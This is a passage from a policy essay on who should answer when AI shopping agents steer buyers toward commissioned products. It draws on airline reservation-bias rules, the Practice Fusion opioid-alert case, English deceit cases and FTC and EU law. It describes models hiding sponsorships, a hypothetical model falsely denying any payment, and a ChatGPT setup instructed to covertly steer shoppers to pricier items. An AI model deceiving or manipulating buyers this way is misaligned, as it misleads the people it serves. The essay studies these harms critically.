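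The ban did not end bias in the reservation systems. GAO's *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992) called for action to eliminate it, and the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) added two more display rules.

By 2004, the US airlines had sold their stakes in the reservation systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) therefore let most of the rules lapse in January and the ban on biased displays lapse at the end of July. The department saw selling bias in their displays as the one remaining way for the systems to distort competition between airlines. A shopping catalog that ranks by commission also sells bias, and it can do so without owning any of the products, so a rule aimed only at owners, like the one from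 1984, would miss it.

### Treatment alerts that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping patient records. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020), the software prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain. If the score was high enough, it offered a menu of treatments that included "Opioid Therapy". An opioid maker had paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million to create this alert, and the maker's marketing department funded the payment and helped with the design.

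The doctor saw the score and the menu, but not the payment or the marketers' part in the design. A doctor who said, "Your pain score is high, and this is one of the recommended treatments," could have been sincere. Doctors had more protection than the model in the headphone example because they could draw on their own training and prescribe something that wasn't on the menu.

MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* reports more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019, citing court documents. That figure measures exposure rather than harm. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* says that doctors wrote "numerous" prescriptions after alerts that drug companies had helped design, but doesn't estimate how many they would have written anyway. Estimating that would require the kind of test described earlier, with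 the same patients and no alert.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion admitted that it had solicited and received kickbacks to influence opioid prescriptions. It agreed to pay $145 million, of which about $26 million was criminal fines and forfeiture. The rest settled civil claims that the company did not admit, including claims about 13 other paid alert arrangements and about false statements to get its software certified. The total is therefore a poor measure of the damage from the opioid alert.

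The settlement also required Practice Fusion to publish documents about its conduct and to have an independent organization approve any sponsored alert before release. A comparable rule for shopping would have an outsider check a paid ranking before the catalog provider switched it on.

The criminal case was possible because the Anti-Kickback Statute makes certain payments in federally funded health care criminal in themselves. A commission on headphones is ordinarily legal, so a buyer who objects has to show that someone deceived them. Courts have long struggled with deception that an honest person passes on.

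### Three English cases about honest messengers

In English common law, the claim for fraud, called deceit, requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or doesn't care whether it is true. This test is hard to apply when one person makes the statement and another knows it is false.

In *Cornfoot v. Fowke* (1840), an agent innocently made a statement that the principal, the person the agent was acting for, knew facts to contradict. *No Liability of Principal in Deceit for Innocent Misrepresentations of Agent*, a US law review comment, explains that the court found no fraud because neither of them intended to deceive. The judges said the result would have been different if the principal had authorized the false statement or deliberately kept the agent ignorant.

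The second situation arose in *Ludgater v. Love* (1881), which Wharton describes in *A Commentary On The Law Of Contracts*. A man who knew his sheep had the rot, a disease, concealed this from his son and sent him to sell them, intending him to say that they were sound. The son told the buyer that the sheep were all right. The court held the father liable for deceit because of his own fraudulent intent, although it found no fraud in the son.

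In the Court of Appeal case *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), Strain employed a firm of estate agents to sell his bungalow. Skinner, one of the agents, told a couple that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. They bought it for £2,400, and cracks soon appeared. The building had already settled four times. Strain knew facts that made Skinner's statement untrue, but he hadn't authorized it and didn't know that Skinner was making it.

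The couple argued that a principal and agent are one person in law, so a court could add Strain's knowledge to Skinner's statement. The judges refused because, in their view, there was "no way of combining an innocent principal and agent so as to produce dishonesty."

The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, had written about this problem as a barrister. He called it a "fraudulent division" if the principal withholds the facts hoping the agent will say something false, and an "innocent division" if the principal fails to share them by oversight. The two can be hard to tell apart. Devlin disbelieved some of Strain's evidence and cleared him of fraud only "with reservations".

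The ruling concerned two individuals, and appeal judge Lord Justice Singleton warned that companies might be treated differently. If a company officer makes an untrue statement while many colleagues know the truth, a court may find that the officer didn't believe it or was careless about whether it was true. The ruling covered only deceit. The couple's lawyer also wanted to sue for negligence, but an earlier decision prevented him from arguing it in that court.

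American law may be more favorable to the buyer. The law review comment found no US case with the same facts, but some states allowed claims for negligent false statements. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treated a principal who intended the agent to say something false as if he had said it himself. If he didn't intend it but should have known the agent would say it, he was liable as if he had made the statement negligently.

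### Applying the cases to a shopping agent

Suppose the buyer of headphones D asks, "Is anyone paying for this recommendation?" The model has no payment label in its context and answers, "No." A careful model would say that it doesn't know, but this one treats a missing label as proof that nobody pays. Its answer is false, because D's seller pays 6%. Who might be liable for deceit depends on why the label was missing:

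| Why the model had no label | Nearest authority | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The operator removed it so that the model would deny any payment | *Ludgater* | The operator is liable |
| A programmer removed it to shorten the text, and nobody considered the effect | *Armstrong* | No deceit, though perhaps negligence in some US states |
| Buyers complained about false denials, and the operator left the code alone | Singleton's remark on carelessness | The operator may be liable |
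| The catalog provider took a flat fee and sent no label, and the operator didn't know | None is close | The operator is probably not liable, and the provider's position is unclear |

These predictions come from cases about people, and as far as the published sources show, no court has applied them to a shopping agent. The third row matters more for software than for estate agents because an operator's code can give the same false answer thousands of times, while Skinner made one statement to one couple. After the first complaints, the operator can hardly call it an oversight.

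The analogy holds best for the operator and its own model. The operator decides what the model reads, just as the father decided what his son knew about the sheep. An operator that deliberately keeps its model ignorant shouldn't be able to use the model's sincerity as a defense.

The catalog provider doesn't fit as well. The son worked for his father, but the model works for the operator, and the catalog provider is usually only the operator's supplier. Romer, another of the *Armstrong* judges, explained that an innocent principal can be liable when an agent's fraud reaches the customer through that principal. If a court treated the catalog provider as the operator's agent, the operator might therefore be liable for the provider's lies. But catalog providers' contracts may well say they are not agents.

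The analogy fails most seriously when the model's statement is true. The father's sheep were diseased and the couple's bungalow was bad security for a loan, but D is the best of the three pairs the model compared. A buyer who never asks about payment may hear nothing false. A claim for deceit would then have to treat the true statement as a misleading half-truth, for example because buyers take "the options I compared" to mean a fair selection.

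A model's knowledge is also different from a person's. Devlin, at the trial of *Armstrong v Strain*, said that deceit requires someone to be fully conscious of a fact, not merely to have it "pigeon-holed" in the brain. Davidson and colleagues' models seem closer to the pigeon-holed case, since most of them recognized the invented substances as fake only when asked directly. It isn't clear what full consciousness of a fact would mean for a model. A log does at least record exactly what the model read, which is better evidence than Devlin had about Strain.

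### US deception law without a guilty mind

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the test for deception that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, uses. To be deceptive, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably under the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision.

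Knowledge and intent are not part of the FTC's test, so the agency could in principle act in a case like *Armstrong*, where everyone was innocent. The test also covers omissions, so a true rationale is not a complete defense.

In the headphone purchase, the buyer isn't told that a commission kept A off the shortlist. Whether that omission misleads a reasonable buyer depends on whom the buyer thinks the assistant works for. Salvi and colleagues' book experiment is relevant to both parts of the test, because few readers noticed the hidden persuasion and some gave up their book once they learned of the sponsorship.

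The FTC also has endorsement guides. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, anyone who recommends a product has to disclose a paid connection that people wouldn't expect. Shopify's instruction to disclose a commission before the buyer acts is based partly on these guides.

That timing assumes the buyer does something, but a buyer who has given the agent a monthly budget may see a receipt and never a recommendation. The operator could disclose its commissions when the buyer sets the budget, but it couldn't yet name the products involved. Search Engine Journal's reporter, who isn't a lawyer, doubts that an agent's pick clearly counts as a recommendation in the FTC's sense, and knew of no ruling on the question as of October 27, 2026.

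### The EU ban on hidden payment for ranking

The closest EU rule that Search Engine Journal found is in Directive 2019/2161, which bans search results that hide "payment specifically for achieving higher ranking". The ban seems to describe the headphone ranker at a commission weight of 3. At a weight of 0, the same commission does not raise a product's rank. The payment label doesn't show this difference, so an authority could not enforce the ban without seeing the ranking rules.

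It is also unclear whether a shopping agent shows anyone "search results", since the ranked list goes to a model and the buyer sees one product. Read narrowly, the ban would cover neither the list, because no consumer searches it, nor the recommendation, because it isn't a list. That would be strange, because the ban would then protect buyers who see the whole list and can look further down, but not buyers who see only one product. A court might well read the ban more broadly, but Search Engine Journal's reporter knew of no decision on this either.

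Sellers are in a somewhat stronger position. The seller of A could use the ranking description required by the Platform-to-Business Regulation (Regulation 2019/1150) to find out why its headphones lost, provided that the regulation covers the catalog and the proposal to repeal it fails.

### The FTC's July 2026 proposal

In July 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a policy statement about AI companies that manipulate their systems' behavior. According to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the agency objects to companies that steer outputs "toward objectives other than those that consumers ask for or expect", whatever their motive. That conduct is very close to the definition of commercial steering.

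However, the FTC's announcement concerns "undisclosed ideological objectives", and its main example is a Colorado law that, in the agency's view, pushes companies to alter accurate outputs. Commissions would be a natural extension, and arguably an easier case, since the objective is money and the evidence is in a contract. But the agency has not said that it will extend the theory to them.

The proposal could apply to operators as well as model developers. Mondaq's legal commentary *FTC’s Proposal Warns Businesses On Accuracy Of AI Output* (2026) interprets it as covering any company that promotes or licenses an AI system or makes claims about its accuracy. An operator that advertises "the best product for you" makes such a claim, but a catalog provider that supplies search results to other companies might not.

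The proposal covers deliberate design choices and excludes ordinary errors. A saved filter that lets through only partners is a deliberate choice, but a programmer who drops a payment label to save space isn't trying to mislead anyone. The proposal therefore leaves out some innocent cases that the general three-part test could cover.

It also sets a high standard for disclosure. The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) reports that a company would have to clearly dispel the idea that its system tries to give the best possible answer. A notice in the terms of service would not be enough. Shopify's suggested sentence, "We may earn a commission on purchases," would probably fall short, because a reader could accept it and still believe the agent had looked for the best headphones.

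None of this is binding. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described the statement as proposed on August 19, and a final version would only explain how the FTC reads existing law. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the government shouldn't become the arbiter of truth and that the FTC should return to protecting consumers. Their objection has much less force against a rule on commissions, because the FTC would have to establish who paid whom rather than which answers are true.

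There is little enforcement history to go by. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier AI initiatives mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do.

### The case for holding the operator responsible

One view holds the operator responsible because it chooses the catalog, writes the instructions, controls the app and, in the headphone example, takes $6 of the $9 commission. It is also the only company the buyer has dealt with. The disclosure duty in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act follows this view.

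Zac and Gal argue that consumer protection law traditionally looks for false claims, omissions and recognizable advertising, while AI assistants influence buyers through what they show and how they describe it. One proposal they take seriously would give AI intermediaries duties like those of a trustee or a lawyer, who must act in the client's interest.

Their evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in which 265 people had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and could keep the change. Those who shopped with a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items spent over a euro more on average than those who used ordinary search, and the products they chose had no better ratings. Participants didn't notice the manipulation. People who used ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini also spent more, partly because the assistants favored established brands. A duty of loyalty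 could cover that harm too, but a rule on hidden payments could not. However, the experiment involved only one cheap purchase, and star ratings are a crude measure of quality.

An operator can disclose only what it knows, which limits operator responsibility. It may not learn whether a commission raised a product's rank or whether a seller paid a flat fee for the top spot. A duty of loyalty would help if it required operators to find out who pays for places in a catalog before choosing it.

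### The case for holding the catalog provider or the model developer responsible

In the two historical cases, the Board regulated the airlines that owned the booking systems, not the travel agents, and the Justice Department pursued the company that built the alerts. This made sense because those companies had designed the screens and knew about the bias. A catalog provider likewise designs its ranker and knows about any bias in it.

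A rule for the catalog provider is also efficient. If a thousand operators use one catalog, a single change to the commission weight removes the steering from all of their agents, while a rule for operators needs a thousand companies to comply. In the headphone example, the provider would give up $3 on each sale of D and the operators would lose $6. Some operators would move to a catalog that still paid them, so the rule would have to cover competing catalogs too.

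The catalog provider can fairly reply that it does not control what happens after it sends a search result. An operator's code can delete a payment label that the provider included. The provider also has no part in writing a system prompt that tells the model to prefer E.

The model developer has a narrower responsibility. Better training could help when a model reads about a sponsorship and leaves it out, as Wu and colleagues' models often did. Developers already set rules on what operators may tell a model to conceal, and they could train models to say "the three options I was given". But a developer can't find out what a particular seller paid a particular catalog. Developers that publish their models' weights also lose control over how operators use them. Operators can test a model for sponsorship omissions before choosing it.

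### Dividing the duties

Sharing responsibility can leave the buyer with nobody to hold to account. The catalog provider says it sent the label, the operator says it trusted the provider's ranking, and the developer says it never saw either company's contracts. If all three are honest, a court may find no one liable for deceit, as happened with Strain and Skinner.

A better division gives each duty to the company best able to carry it out:

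| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Payment changed the ranking, and the search result didn't say so | Catalog provider |
| The operator's code, filter or instructions favored a seller or hid a payment | Operator |
| The model read a payment label and didn't mention it | Operator, by printing the label in its app; model developer, through training |

The buyer can't tell which of these happened, so it makes sense for the operator to answer to the buyer first and then recover its losses from the catalog provider or the developer when they are at fault. The operator has logs, which make it better able than the buyer to trace the failure. It could also require its catalog provider by contract to label every payment that affects the ranking.

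A large retailer could probably get its catalog provider to promise to disclose payments that affect ranking. A two-person company that connects its agent to a catalog of a billion products would have to accept the provider's standard terms. If the law made only operators responsible, small ones would carry the risk of payments they had no way to discover, and some would stop building independent shopping agents. That would leave more of the market to companies that run both the catalog and the assistant. The law should therefore also require catalog providers to disclose payments and their effect on ranking, whatever their contracts say.
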